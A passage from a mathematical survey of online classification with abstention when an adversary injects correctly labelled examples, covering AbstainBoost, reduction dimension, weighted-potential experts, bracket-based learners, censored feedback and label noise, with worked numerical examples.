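
There are about $\log L$ layers, and each discards at most $s$ predictions of any candidate, so the learner abstains at most about $s \log L$ times more than the good candidate. For the majority to be wrong, many candidates must be wrong at once, and none of them can contribute more than $M$ mistakes. This limits the learner's mistakes to order

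$$\frac{(M + \log T)\,T \log L}{s}.$$

The size of the bank determines the exponents in the final bound. Let $\varepsilon = T^{-\alpha}$, and ignore logarithms and factors of $d$. The good candidate wrongly abstains about $T^{1-\alpha}$ times and needs a bank of about $1/\varepsilon = T^\alpha$ examples. The number of possible banks is exponential in bank size, so $\log L$ is also about $T^\alpha$. To keep the extra abstentions $s \log L$ down to $T^{1-\alpha}$, the learner must set $s$ to about $T^{1-2\alpha}$. It then makes on the order of $T \cdot T^\alpha / T^{1-2\alpha} = T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes.

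The precise theorem covers every class of VC dimension $d$, any oblivious adversary and any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3:

$$\text{Mistakes} = O(T^{3\alpha}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = O\big(d^2 (\log T)^{5/3}\, T^{1-\alpha}\big).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1/4$ makes both of order $T^{3/4}$, apart from factors of $d$ and $\log T$. This was the first guarantee for all VC classes that did not require knowing the distribution. The weighted-history learner has since improved it to the optimal $\sqrt{dT}$ for oblivious adversaries.

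With the constants in the proof, a run of a million rounds with $d = 10$ is too short for AbstainBoost to use its estimates. A block contains at least 200,000 examples and a bank at least 129 blocks, so the good candidate would first need about 26 million clean rounds.

### Steering the version space

The procedure for combining candidates works against any adversary, but the good candidate's estimates may fail if the adversary adapts. The bank is a fair sample for judging a version space chosen without looking at it. An adaptive adversary, however, has seen the bank and can steer the candidate towards a version space for which the bank gives misleading estimates.

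In the earlier example, the class consists of the rules that give label 1 to a single point of $[0,1]$, and clean examples are uniform. Once the bank is complete, the adversary injects a copy of every example in it. All the copies have label 0, so no remaining hypothesis gives label 1 to any point in the bank. The candidate therefore estimates that a fresh draw lands in the disagreement region with probability 0, although the true probability is 1. As a result, it abstains throughout the region, and so on every later clean example.

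Yu and Blanchard defend against this by letting the candidate update its version space only after a mistake. In the example, the candidate correctly predicts 0 on every copy, so the attack has no effect. In general, the candidate makes fewer than $5d^2 \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, so fewer than that many labelled examples ever restrict its version space. The adversary may still choose these examples based on the bank, so the estimates must be accurate for every version space that so few examples can produce.

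Reduction dimension measures how many such version spaces the bank can tell apart. For a set $A$ of labelled examples, let $\mathcal{F} \cap A$ be the hypotheses in $\mathcal{F}$ that agree with every label in $A$. The $l$-reduction dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ is a number $D_l$ such that, for every $n \geq D_l$ and any points $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\Big|\big\{(\mathcal{F} \cap A)\big|_{\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} : |A| \leq l\big\}\Big| \leq n^{D_l}.$$

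The vertical bar with the points means only the labellings of those points matter, so two version spaces that allow the same labellings count as one. VC dimension limits the number of labellings of $n$ points, whereas reduction dimension limits the number of different sets of labellings that remain possible after $l$ labels.

For example, thresholds on 100 points allow 101 labellings, one for each position of the cut-off relative to the points. These labellings have $2^{101}$ subsets, but labelled examples can only narrow the cut-off to an unbroken range of positions. There are 5,151 such ranges, plus the empty set, however many labels the learner has used.

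A candidate's estimates depend only on how its version space labels the $mN$ points in the bank, so the adversary can choose among at most about $(mN)^{D_l}$ version spaces that give different estimates. For any one of these, the probability of a bad median falls exponentially with the number of blocks. A standard uniform-convergence argument then shows that order $D_l \log(N D_l)$ blocks are enough for the estimates to be accurate on all of them at once, with high probability.

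### Which classes have a small reduction dimension

For linear classifiers in $p$ dimensions, the $l$-reduction dimension is of order $p^2 l$. The proof uses the fact that the possible labellings of a set of points depend only on the signs of certain determinants, each involving $p + 1$ of the points. If $n$ points are fixed and the adversary chooses $l$ more, these determinants are about $(n+l)^{p+1}$ polynomials in the $pl$ coordinates of the chosen points. Warren's theorem, from algebraic geometry, limits the number of sign patterns of these polynomials to roughly $(n+l)^{p(p+1)l}$, which has an exponent of order $p^2 l$.

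Yu and Blanchard also show that the reduction dimension is about $l$ for classes of VC dimension 1 and for the class of sets with a bounded number of points. They say they know of no natural VC class whose reduction dimension is infinite.

The reduction dimension given for rectangles in $p$ dimensions is $4p + 1$ for every $l$, which is too small even for intervals on a line. If the adversary gives label 0 to $l$ of $n$ points, each choice of the $l$ points leaves a different version space, because a short interval could still contain any one of the other points. This produces at least $\binom{n}{l}$ version spaces, which exceeds $n^5$ when $l > 5$ and $n$ is large. The proof treats a label 0 as a separate restriction on each side of the rectangle, but a label 0 only rules out the rectangles that contain the point. Counting the possible positions of the $l$ points in each coordinate gives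 order $pl$ instead, so rectangles still have a finite reduction dimension and remain learnable by this method.

Against adaptive adversaries, AbstainBoost still makes order $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes for $\alpha$ up to 1/3, and its bound on wrongful abstentions becomes

$$O\big(T^{1-\alpha}\, d^2 \log T\, (\log T + D \log D)^{2/3}\big),$$

where $D$ is the reduction dimension for about $5d^2 \log T$ labels. For linear classifiers $D$ is of order $p^4 \log T$, so the factor that multiplies $T^{1-\alpha}$ is about $p^{2 + 8/3}$, or $p^{4.67}$, with logarithms. The balanced rate is $T^{3/4}$ in every dimension, whereas the better rate of $T^{2/3}$ that Edelman and Goel had proved applied only to half-planes.

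### A poll of shattered witnesses

The exponent $3\alpha$ is high because there are so many candidates. Ignoring smaller factors, the number of mistakes is of order $(\log L)^2/\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = T^{-\alpha}$, $\log L$ is about $T^\alpha$, which gives about $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues reduced $\log L$ to a power of $\log T$ by showing that a candidate needs only a small part of its bank.

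Their candidate, which they call an expert, replaces the separate levels with the weighted shattering potential, setting $\beta = T$. For a block $S$ of $N$ clean examples, let $\hat\rho^S_k(V)$ be the fraction of subsets of size $k$ that $V$ shatters. The block's potential is

$$\Theta^S(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} T^k \hat\rho^S_k(V).$$

For a new example $x$ and each label $b$, let $r_j$ be the share of block $j$'s potential that would remain, which is $\Theta^{S_j}(V^{x \to b})$ divided by $\Theta^{S_j}(V)$. The expert takes the average of these shares over the $m$ blocks as its score for the label:

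$$a_b = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m}{m}.$$

It abstains if both scores exceed 3/4 and otherwise predicts the label with the higher score.

For thresholds with a single block of 1,000 examples and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the potential is $1 + 1{,}000{,}000 \times 4/1{,}000 = 4{,}001$ if four of the examples lie in the gap that contains the cut-off. If a new example has one of the four on its left and three on its right, label 0 would put the cut-off to its right and leave a potential of 3,001, while label 1 would leave 1,001. The scores are about 0.75 and 0.25, so the expert predicts 0. It abstains only inside a gap that contains no bank examples, where both scores are 1.

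The scores can also be read as probabilities. Suppose we draw a random shattered subset of the bank, called a witness, by first choosing a block and then choosing a subset in proportion to its share of that block's potential. The score $a_b$ equals the probability that the version space still shatters the witness after $x$ receives label $b$. In the threshold example, the witness is almost always one of the four points in the gap, and three of those four are still shattered after $x$ receives label 0.

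The expert can estimate its scores from a small sample of witnesses. Because the reduction dimension is finite, some list of about $D \log(dD)$ witnesses gives every possible score to within 1/64. Each witness contains at most $d$ examples, so the length of the list doesn't depend on the size of the bank. The expert needs a new list after each mistake because the version space has changed.

The learner can't tell which lists are accurate, so it runs one expert for every possible sequence of lists. The proof requires only one good expert. Specifying an expert takes order $d^2 D \log(dD) \log T$ round indices, whereas the earlier method had to specify a whole bank.

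The good expert makes few mistakes for the usual reason. With all its lists accurate, each mistake reduces the geometric mean of the block potentials to less than 15/16 of its value. That mean starts at no more than $(1+T)^d$ and never falls below 1, so the expert makes at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{d \ln(1+T)}{\ln(16/15)} \right\rceil$$

mistakes with any one bank. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions, where $d = 11$, this is 2,355 mistakes in a million rounds.

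For wrongful abstentions, the proof uses exchangeability only between clean examples. With the version space fixed, it treats each of $N + 1$ clean draws in turn as the new example and the other $N$ as the block. At most $d + 4(N+1)/T$ of the draws would leave the block's potential large enough under both labels to favour abstention. A fresh clean draw therefore has this effect on a block with probability about $d/N$. The injections affect the argument only through the version space, and the reduction dimension makes the bound hold for every version space the adversary could produce.

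### Rewarding experts that predict

Blanchard and colleagues also replaced the layered vote with a single set of weights. Each of the $L$ experts starts with weight $1/L$. The learner chooses a share $\kappa$ below 1/2 and a small rate $\gamma$, and treats each round as follows:

- If experts with less than a share $\kappa$ of the total weight predict 0, and less than a share $\kappa$ predict 1, the learner abstains. It then multiplies the weight of every expert that did predict by $1 + \gamma$.
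- Otherwise it predicts the label with more weight behind it. It then halves the weight of every expert that predicted the wrong label.

The reward stops the learner from abstaining too often. If the good expert repeatedly predicts while the learner abstains, the expert's weight grows until the learner has to follow its predictions.

To see how this limits both errors, let $Q$ be the number of rounds on which the learner abstains but the good expert predicts, and let $M$ be the most mistakes that expert can make. When the learner makes a mistake, at least a share $\kappa$ of the weight was behind the wrong label, so the total falls by a factor of at least $1 - \kappa/2$. When the learner abstains, experts with less than a share $2\kappa$ receive the reward, so the total grows by at most a factor of $1 + 2\kappa\gamma$. The good expert ends with a weight of at least $(1+\gamma)^Q\, 2^{-M}/L$,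 which can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\text{Mistakes} + Q \ln(1+\gamma) \leq \ln L + M \ln 2 + 2\kappa\gamma T.$$

Let $R = 1 + \ln L + M \ln 2$ and set $\gamma = R/(2\kappa T)$, assuming this is at most 1. The right side is then at most $2R$, so the learner makes at most $4R/\kappa$ mistakes and abstains on at most $8\kappa T$ rounds where the good expert would have predicted. None of these steps involves probability, so they also hold against an adaptive adversary.

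When $\kappa$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the number of mistakes is of order $(M + \log L)/\varepsilon$, compared with $(M + \log T)(\log L)^2/\varepsilon$ for the layered vote. This change alone would reduce AbstainBoost's mistakes from $T^{3\alpha}$ to $T^{2\alpha}$, and combining it with the short lists reduces them to $T^\alpha$.

### Banks that double in size

The remaining obstacle is that the new expert, unlike AbstainBoost's candidates, doesn't guess labels while it collects its bank. It abstains until it has seen $Nm$ clean examples, and after that it wrongly abstains about $8dT/N$ times. A larger bank reduces the later wrongful abstentions but adds to the initial ones. Their smallest total is of order $\sqrt{dmT}$, so the learner couldn't bring its wrongful abstentions below about $\sqrt{T}$, however many mistakes it made.

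Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by letting the expert start with a small bank and replace it in phases. The first bank contains only $md$ clean examples, in blocks of $d$. Each phase lasts until the number of clean examples has doubled, and the next phase uses all of them as its bank. In phase $j$, counting from 0, the expert receives $md\,2^j$ new clean examples and abstains on each with probability about $8/2^j$. Every phase therefore produces about $8md$ wrongful abstentions, whatever its length. The number of phases grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds $T$ (a million rounds contain at most 20), so the total is of order $md \log T$.

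The resulting learner works against any adaptive adversary and for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Mistakes} = O(d^2 D \log^4 T + T^\alpha), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = O(T^{1-\alpha}\, d^2 D \log^4 T).$$

Here $D$ is the reduction dimension for about $15\,d \ln T$ labels, which for linear classifiers is of order $p^3 \log T$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{Mistakes} = O(p^5 \log^5 T + T^\alpha), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = O(T^{1-\alpha}\, p^5 \log^5 T).$$

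The powers of $T$ are the same as in the lower bound for oblivious adversaries, so for classes with a small reduction dimension, adaptivity increases the best achievable error by at most a factor that depends on the dimensions and on $\log T$.

Blanchard and colleagues state that they used the AI models GPT 5.6 Pro and GPT 6 Astra late in the project to improve parts of these proofs. They had developed the main results and initial proofs before then, and they checked the parts the models had helped with.

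### Ten dimensions and a million rounds

For $p = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, $p^5$ is 100,000 and $\log^5 T$ is about 503,000, so their product is about 50 billion, or 50,000 times the number of rounds. A learner that always abstains makes no mistakes and at most a million wrongful abstentions, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this size unless its unspecified constant is extremely small. If the constant were 1, the sum of the two bounds would fall below $T$ only after about 15 trillion rounds.

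The construction itself also needs a longer stream. With all unspecified constants again set to 1, the reduction dimension is about 236,000. Before making its first prediction, the expert then needs more than six million blocks of at least 11 clean examples each, or about 70 million clean examples in total.

### Brackets in place of banks

In the same month, Montasser gave a different learner for linear classifiers, which depends much less on the dimension and doesn't guess which rounds are clean. Each of its experts is a bracket, a pair of rules $b^-$ and $b^+$ such that $b^-$ never gives a higher label than $b^+$. A bracket contains a hypothesis $h$ if $b^-(x) \leq h(x) \leq b^+(x)$ for every $x$. The expert predicts where its two rules agree and abstains where they differ, so it never makes a mistake if its bracket contains the target.

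The learner divides the stream into epochs and abstains throughout the first. At the start of each later epoch, it builds a collection of brackets that together contain every hypothesis. The two rules in each bracket agree on every past example. In each round, the learner then draws an expert at random according to the experts' weights, and it lowers an expert's weight when that expert errs.

The past examples include all the clean ones, even though the learner can't identify them. Every expert would therefore have predicted on every past clean example. If the class of rules used in the brackets has finite VC dimension $d_{\mathcal{B}}$, standard theory implies that every expert will rarely abstain on a fresh clean draw. Injected examples can't weaken this guarantee, because they only add conditions that the brackets must satisfy.

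For example, the copying attack fails. If each hypothesis gives label 1 to a single point, each gap between neighbouring past examples has one expert, which abstains inside the gap and predicts 0 elsewhere. Each past example also has one expert, which predicts 1 at that example and 0 elsewhere. Copies create no new gaps, and a fresh clean example rarely falls in the gap of the expert that the learner draws.

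The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of brackets needed in the worst case over distributions when the two rules in each may differ with probability at most $1/(2T)$. If all labels are correct, the learner satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Mistakes}] = O(T^\alpha \log \mathcal{N}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] = O(T^{1-\alpha} + d_{\mathcal{B}} \log^2 T)$$

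against any adversary, for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With epochs of about $T^{1-\alpha}$ rounds, the first epoch accounts for the term $T^{1-\alpha}$, and each of the $T^\alpha$ epochs costs order $\log \mathcal{N}$ mistakes. For linear classifiers, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is of order $p \log(pT)$ and $d_{\mathcal{B}}$ is of order $p^2 \log p$.

The table evaluates the three general bounds for $p = 10$ and a million rounds, with all unspecified constants set to 1.

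| Learner | $\alpha$ | Mistakes | Expected wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstainBoost, leaving out logarithms | 1/4 | 32,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Blanchard and colleagues | 1/2 | 50 billion | 50 trillion |
| Montasser | 1/2 | 161,000 | 45,000 |

Only Montasser's figures are below the number of rounds. Setting $\alpha$ to about 0.32 improves them to about 12,700 mistakes and 56,600 wrongful abstentions, together 7% of the stream. But both figures depend on unspecified constants, and if those constants made both 15 times larger, the bound would be useless here.

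The bracketing method also covers some richer classes, including intersections of half-spaces and feed-forward neural networks with threshold activations. The mistake bound of Blanchard and colleagues holds on every stream, whereas Montasser's holds only in expectation.

### All VC classes against an adaptive adversary

Each of these results requires more than finite VC dimension, such as a finite reduction dimension or a small bracketing number. Yu and Blanchard ask whether some learner can keep both errors below $\mathrm{poly}(d) \cdot T^{c}$, with $c < 1$, for every class of VC dimension $d$ and every adaptive adversary. They expect VC dimension to determine what is learnable against adaptive adversaries, as it does against oblivious ones. Blanchard and colleagues still list the question as open.

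The known lower bounds don't rule this out, since they come from oblivious adversaries and allow totals of order $\sqrt{dT}$. The guarantees for combining experts hold for any class and any adversary, so that step isn't an obstacle either. Yu and Blanchard point out that it would be enough to solve a problem that looks easier, in which the learner receives clean examples in advance, fewer than $T$ by a factor of some power of $T$, and must then make few errors. But the adversary has seen those examples too, and without a limit on the number of version spaces it can produce, it may always be able to find one on which the examples are misleading.

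## When labels are withheld or noisy

Most of the learners so far see a correct label after every round. Goel and colleagues suggested relaxing this by hiding the label whenever the learner abstains, or by allowing labels that no hypothesis fits. Hiding labels barely changes the general guarantees, but it makes thresholds much harder to learn without knowing the clean distribution. Wrong labels weaken the guarantees more, and the only logarithmic guarantee against them covers thresholds with a known distribution.

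### Labels only after predictions

Under censored feedback, the learner sees every example but sees its label only if it makes a prediction. For example, a doctor who refers a patient elsewhere may never hear the diagnosis.

A learner that knows the clean distribution $D$ does not need the withheld labels, because the weighted-potential learner uses labels only after its mistakes, and it always sees those labels.

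Without $D$, censoring can cause large losses even on thresholds. Suppose the adversary divides a million rounds into 1,414 blocks of 707 and repeats a single example throughout each block. The first block's example is 0.5, and each later block uses the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie, given the true labels of the earlier blocks. The adversary draws the cut-off at random in advance, so each new midpoint has label 1 with probability 1/2. It also picks one block at random to be clean, and the clean distribution always produces that block's example.

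With full feedback, the disagreement-based learner abstains once per block, after which the label is revealed. Only one of those abstentions falls in the clean block, so it makes one wrongful abstention. With censored feedback, a block's label is revealed during that block only if the learner predicts, and its first prediction there is wrong with probability 1/2. If it never predicts in the block, it abstains 707 times, and the block is clean with probability 1/1,414, which adds 1/2 to its expected wrongful abstentions. Every block therefore adds at least 1/2 to the expected total of errors and wrongful abstentions, which is at least 707. In general, this lower bound is about $\sqrt{T/2}$, whereas with full feedback the total on thresholds is at most of order $\log T$.

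### Why the revealed labels make a biased history

The weighted-history learner for an unknown distribution needs a label for every example in its history. The simplest adaptation to withheld labels would be to store only the examples whose labels the learner has seen.

This fails immediately on the children of the root in a tree of paths. With an empty history, neither label for a new child would lower the potential, so the learner abstains. It then receives no label and stores nothing, so its history stays empty and it abstains on every later child in the stream.

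The general reason, according to Blanchard and colleagues, is that the learner would store an example only if it had been willing to predict on it, so its own decisions would determine which examples are in its history. The exchangeability argument relies on the newest clean example being interchangeable with the earlier ones in the same history. The argument does not hold here, because reordering the clean examples could change which ones the learner stored.

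### Keeping the examples without their labels

Their remedy is to store every example without its label and to keep the version space separately. Let $U$ be the list of all past examples and $V$ the version space. The potential adds up the sets of past examples that $V$ shatters:

$$\widehat\Theta^u(V;U) = \sum_{I\,:\,V \text{ shatters } U_I} \; \prod_{i \in I} \lambda_i,$$

where $I$ runs over sets of positions in the history, $U_I$ denotes the examples at those positions, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight of example $i$. The weight starts at $\beta$ and grows with age, as it does under full feedback. The learner then proceeds as follows:

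1. When $x$ arrives, it computes the potential with $V^{x\to 0}$ and with $V^{x\to 1}$ in place of $V$, then predicts or abstains by the same three-quarters rule as before.
2. After a mistake, it restricts $V$ to the hypotheses that give $x$ its true label. After a correct prediction or an abstention, it leaves $V$ unchanged.
3. It adds $x$ to $U$ without a label.
4. At regular intervals it resets $V$ to the whole class, but it keeps $U$.

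Suppose that the examples are children of the root and $\beta = 0.001$, and ignore the growth of the weights. After $m$ different children, the potential is $1 + 0.001m$, because $V$ shatters each child alone but no pair. Label 1 for a new child would determine the labels of all the others and reduce the potential to 1. The learner therefore abstains on the first 334 children and then predicts 0, almost exactly as it would with full feedback.

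Extra copies of an example can't hide uncertainty from this learner, because its history contains no labels for them to confirm. Copying every clean example defeats the full-feedback version on single-point rules, but here it only raises the potential and makes the learner predict sooner. The proof still covers only oblivious adversaries.

### Why the version space restarts

The resets limit the number of version spaces that the proof has to cover, although the learner discards labels that it got by making mistakes.

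For a fixed version space, a shattered set has at most $d$ members, as usual, and past clean examples indicate how a fresh clean draw is likely to behave. Such a draw therefore rarely makes the learner abstain.

The actual version space isn't fixed, because it depends on earlier mistakes and so on the clean examples themselves. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove the bound for all possible version spaces at once. If $m$ mistakes determine the version space, there are about $T^m$ choices for the rounds on which they happened, and the proof pays for the logarithm of that number, $m \log T$. Without restarts, $m$ could be of order $\beta T$. Restarting every

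$$W = \left\lceil \frac{d \ln(T+1)}{\beta} \right\rceil$$

rounds keeps it to order $d \log T$.

For every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the learner then satisfies

$$\text{Mistakes} \leq \frac{4\beta T}{\ln(4/3)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \leq C\left(\frac{d}{\beta} + d \ln^3(2T)\right).$$

The first bound holds on every stream, and the second holds against any oblivious adversary. Half of the mistake bound comes from the potential's normal growth and half from the restarts, each of which can raise the potential by a factor of up to $(T+1)^{2d}$. The cubed logarithm comes from the number of mistakes between restarts, the number of rounds on which each mistake could have occurred, and the sum over clean examples.

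For $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\beta = \sqrt{d/T} \approx 0.0032$, the learner restarts its version space every 43,689 rounds. It makes at most about 43,970 mistakes, roughly twice the bound of 21,500 for the full-feedback learner with the same $\beta$. In the bound on wrongful abstentions, the term $d/\beta$ is about 3,160 and the term $d \ln^3(2T)$ is about 30,500. The second term stays larger until $T$ is nearly a billion.

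On long enough streams, setting $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$ makes both errors of order $\sqrt{dT}$, as with full feedback. The lower bound for full feedback applies here too, so censoring worsens the balanced worst-case rate by at most a constant factor. But the proof for censored feedback assumes that the clean examples are drawn independently. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether a random order would be enough, as it is for their full-feedback learner.

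### Guessed labels against an adaptive adversary

The learners for adaptive adversaries combine many experts, each with its own guess about which past rounds were clean. Under censored feedback, the label stays hidden when the combined learner abstains, so an expert that predicted wrongly on that round cannot update its version space.

Yu and Blanchard solved this by building guessed labels into the experts. Each expert has a list of rounds on which to update, with a guessed label for each round, and the learner runs one expert for every possible list. One of these lists contains exactly the rounds on which the good expert would err, with the correct labels, so the expert with that list makes the same decisions as the good expert without receiving any labels.

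The step that combines the experts needs few changes. In Yu and Blanchard's layered vote, the learner discards a candidate after a certain number of mistakes, and under censored feedback it counts only the mistakes it can see. The weighted vote of Blanchard and colleagues needs no change, because it uses labels only on rounds where the learner predicts.

There are many extra experts, but the mistake bound depends only on the logarithm of the total number of experts. For linear classifiers in ten dimensions and a million rounds, an expert may carry up to 47,100 guessed labels, which adds about 683,000 to that logarithm. The lists of past examples that the experts already carry add more. Blanchard and colleagues' adaptive guarantee therefore still holds under censoring, with only a larger constant.

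Censored feedback weakens the guarantee more for Yu and Blanchard's method against oblivious adversaries. With full feedback, their candidate updates after every label, so its version space doesn't depend on its bank of clean examples. With censored feedback, it updates only after its own mistakes, which do depend on the bank, so the estimates have to be accurate for many more version spaces. The factor $d^2$ in the bound on wrongful abstentions becomes $d^{10/3}$, and for $d = 10$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the required number of blocks rises from 185 to about 763,000.

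### What one wrong label does

A wrong label can mislead the learner permanently rather than just slow it down, as a hidden label does. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.5, and the labels so far place it between 0.45 and 0.60. The example 0.47 then arrives with its label flipped from 0 to 1. The version space now contains only cut-offs above 0.45 and up to 0.47, which excludes the true cut-off.

The disagreement-based learner will then predict 1 at 0.48 instead of abstaining, although the true label is 0. If it sees the correct label there, no threshold fits all the data and the version space is empty. At a flip rate of 1%, a million rounds contain about 10,000 wrong labels.

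The earlier proofs all relied on the target staying in the version space, which kept the potentials from falling below 1 and so limited the number of mistakes. That limit no longer holds once the target is eliminated. Counting attackable examples also fails, because it relies on correct labels eliminating only wrong hypotheses.

### Thresholds with random flips

Heinzler gave the first theoretical analysis of injections combined with label noise. In the main model, each label flips independently with probability $\eta < 1/2$, on clean and injected rounds alike. The adversary can choose which examples receive labels but not when a label flips. The learner knows $D$ and $\eta$ and sees a label after every round.

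Even the target would seem wrong on about $\eta T$ rounds, so Heinzler measures mistakes relative to it:

$$\text{Excess mistakes} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \mathbf{1}[\hat y_t = 1-y_t] - \mathbf{1}[f^*(x_t) = 1-y_t] \Big),$$

where $y_t$ is the label after any flip. This definition has an odd consequence: the learner gains credit when it abstains on a flipped label. With $\eta = 0.1$, a learner that always abstained would score about $-100{,}000$ over a million rounds. Comparing the two only on rounds where the learner predicts avoids this, and Heinzler's argument gives the same bound for that version.

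The learner still abstains wherever the remaining thresholds disagree, but it waits for many labels before it eliminates any of them:

1. It divides the disagreement region into three intervals with equal probability under $D$.
2. It abstains throughout the region and predicts outside it, where all remaining thresholds agree.
3. It waits until $M = 16 \ln T/(1-2\eta)^2$ examples have landed in the middle interval.
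4. It calculates each threshold's error rate on those $M$ examples. It drops every threshold whose rate exceeds the lowest by more than $\Delta = (1-2\eta)/2$, then starts again with the smaller region.

At least half of the $M$ examples lie on one side of the true cut-off. Suppose they lie to its right. Every threshold in the right-hand interval disagrees with the target on all of them, so it should show many more errors and be eliminated. The region then loses a third of its probability.

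The learner waits for $M$ examples in the middle of the region before updating. If any $M$ examples in the region could trigger an update, the adversary could inject them all near one end. Almost every remaining threshold would label them identically, so the update would eliminate very little. The adversary can still avoid the middle, but the learner abstains on those injections without penalty. A clean example on which the learner abstains falls in the middle with probability 1/3, so the expected number of wrongful abstentions before each update is at most $3M$.

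Heinzler's theorem states at most 1 expected excess mistake and

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Wrongful abstentions}] \leq 6M\,\frac{\ln\!\big(T/(12M) + 3/2\big)}{\ln(3/2)} + 1,$$

which is of order $\log^2 T$ for a fixed flip rate. For a million rounds, the bound gives the following values:

| Flip rate $\eta$ | Examples per update, $M$ | Expected wrongful abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 346 | 28,100 |
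| 25% | 885 | 59,700 |
| 40% | 5,527 | 229,600 |

With correct labels, the disagreement-based learner needs only about 28 wrongful abstentions, and it doesn't have to know $D$.

The constants in the theorem are too small because the proof uses too high an estimate of how reliably step 4 works. A threshold that disagrees with the target on just over half of the $M$ examples has an expected excess error rate barely above $\Delta$, so it is about as likely to be kept as dropped. Halving $\Delta$ and tripling $M$ fixes this. The change raises the bound at a flip rate of 10% to about 45,000 but leaves the order of growth the same. The proof also treats the examples as fixed while the flips vary, which is appropriate for an adversary that doesn't react to the noisy labels.

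Like the disagreement-based learner for correct labels, this one learns only from rounds on which it abstained, so it can't also handle censored feedback.

### Labels that no hypothesis fits

Heinzler's bounds also hold under Massart noise, where the probability that a label is flipped may vary between examples but never exceeds some $\eta < 1/2$. They don't extend to Tsybakov noise, where that probability can come arbitrarily close to 1/2 on a small share of clean examples.

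In the fully agnostic case, the labels can have any relationship to the hypotheses. Heinzler still defines an injected example as correctly labelled if its label comes from the same conditional distribution as the label of a clean example at that point. The target is now the hypothesis with the lowest error under $D$, which may be wrong most of the time in some rare region. An adversary can inject examples from that region to make a worse hypothesis look better. When flip probabilities stay below 1/2, by contrast, the target gives the more likely label everywhere, so even injected examples are evidence in its favour.

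Heinzler also drafted a learner that predicts inside the disagreement region when a mistake would be informative, as the level-by-level learner does with correct labels, but it has no proven guarantee. If it updated only on examples in the middle interval, the adversary could inject only in the outer intervals and cause mistakes without triggering an update. For general classes of finite VC dimension, the usual way to compare error rates requires independent examples, and the examples are not independent when an adversary injects some of them.

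Montasser's learner, which uses brackets as its experts, has no elimination step. Its brackets together contain every hypothesis regardless of the labels, so a wrong label can lower a bracket's weight but can't remove the target. A bracket that contains the best hypothesis errs only where that hypothesis errs. With $T^\alpha$ epochs and $\mathcal{N}$ brackets, the standard guarantee for weighted experts limits the expected excess mistakes to order $\sqrt{T^{1+\alpha}\log \mathcal{N}}$. Wrongful abstentions remain of order $T^{1-\alpha}$ plus logarithmic terms, because their bound doesn't involve the labels. Setting $\alpha = 1/3$ makes both about $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the class. This is much worse than $\log^2 T$, but the learner requires neither knowledge of $D$ nor any limit on the noise.

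Edelman and Goel, reviewing earlier work in February 2026, cite Heinzler's thesis for the agnostic variant. No published results in this model appear to cover more than two labels or real-valued targets.

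## What changes when every abstention costs or the test points arrive together

The guarantees for the prediction game depend on three rules. The learner can abstain on injected examples without penalty, it sees true labels as the stream goes on, and it must respond to injected examples as well as learn from them. Several related models each change one of these rules, and comparing them with the game shows how much each rule contributes to the guarantees.

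### Paying for every abstention

If every abstention counted against the learner, the midpoint attack on thresholds would work whether or not the learner abstained. Over a million rounds, the expected number of mistakes and counted abstentions would be at least 500,000, instead of at most about 28.

The learner cannot rely on clean rounds here, because the adversary need not allow any, so work on this version assumes a fully adversarial stream. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied the strictest form, in which every prediction must be correct and the learner tries to abstain as rarely as possible. They were interested in agents that explore an unfamiliar environment and need to tell what they have learned from what they have not. Their learner sees the label only after it abstains, the reverse of censored feedback. Since the labels are correct and its predictions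 must be too, the learner already knows the label whenever it predicts and loses no information by not seeing it.

For a finite class $\mathcal{F}$, the disagreement-based learner abstains at most $|\mathcal{F}| - 1$ times, because each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis. In an example from Li and colleagues, a bar has $n$ regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict which groups will have a fight. With 20 customers there are 1,048,576 possible groups but only 380 ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 379 times.

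Other classes are much worse. In one, each rule gives label 1 to exactly one of $2^{20}$ points. A single mistake identifies the target, but a learner that may never err has to abstain on up to 1,048,575 points.

### Allowing a few mistakes

*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) lets the learner make up to $k$ mistakes. Their learner counts the hypotheses in the version space that support each label. The learner abstains if the smaller group has more than $s$ members, and otherwise predicts the label of the larger group. Each abstention eliminates more than $s$ hypotheses, whichever label is right, and a mistake leaves at most $s$.

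Suppose there are a million possible thresholds and the learner may make one mistake. With $s = 1{,}000$, it abstains at most 1,000 times before the mistake and at most 1,000 times afterwards. In general, $k$ mistakes reduce the number of abstentions to at most

$$(k+1)\,|\mathcal{F}|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

Sayedi and colleagues point out the link with a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With a single egg, one has to try every floor in turn. A spare egg, which corresponds to a permitted mistake, allows one to skip floors until the first egg breaks and then use the second to check the floors just skipped.

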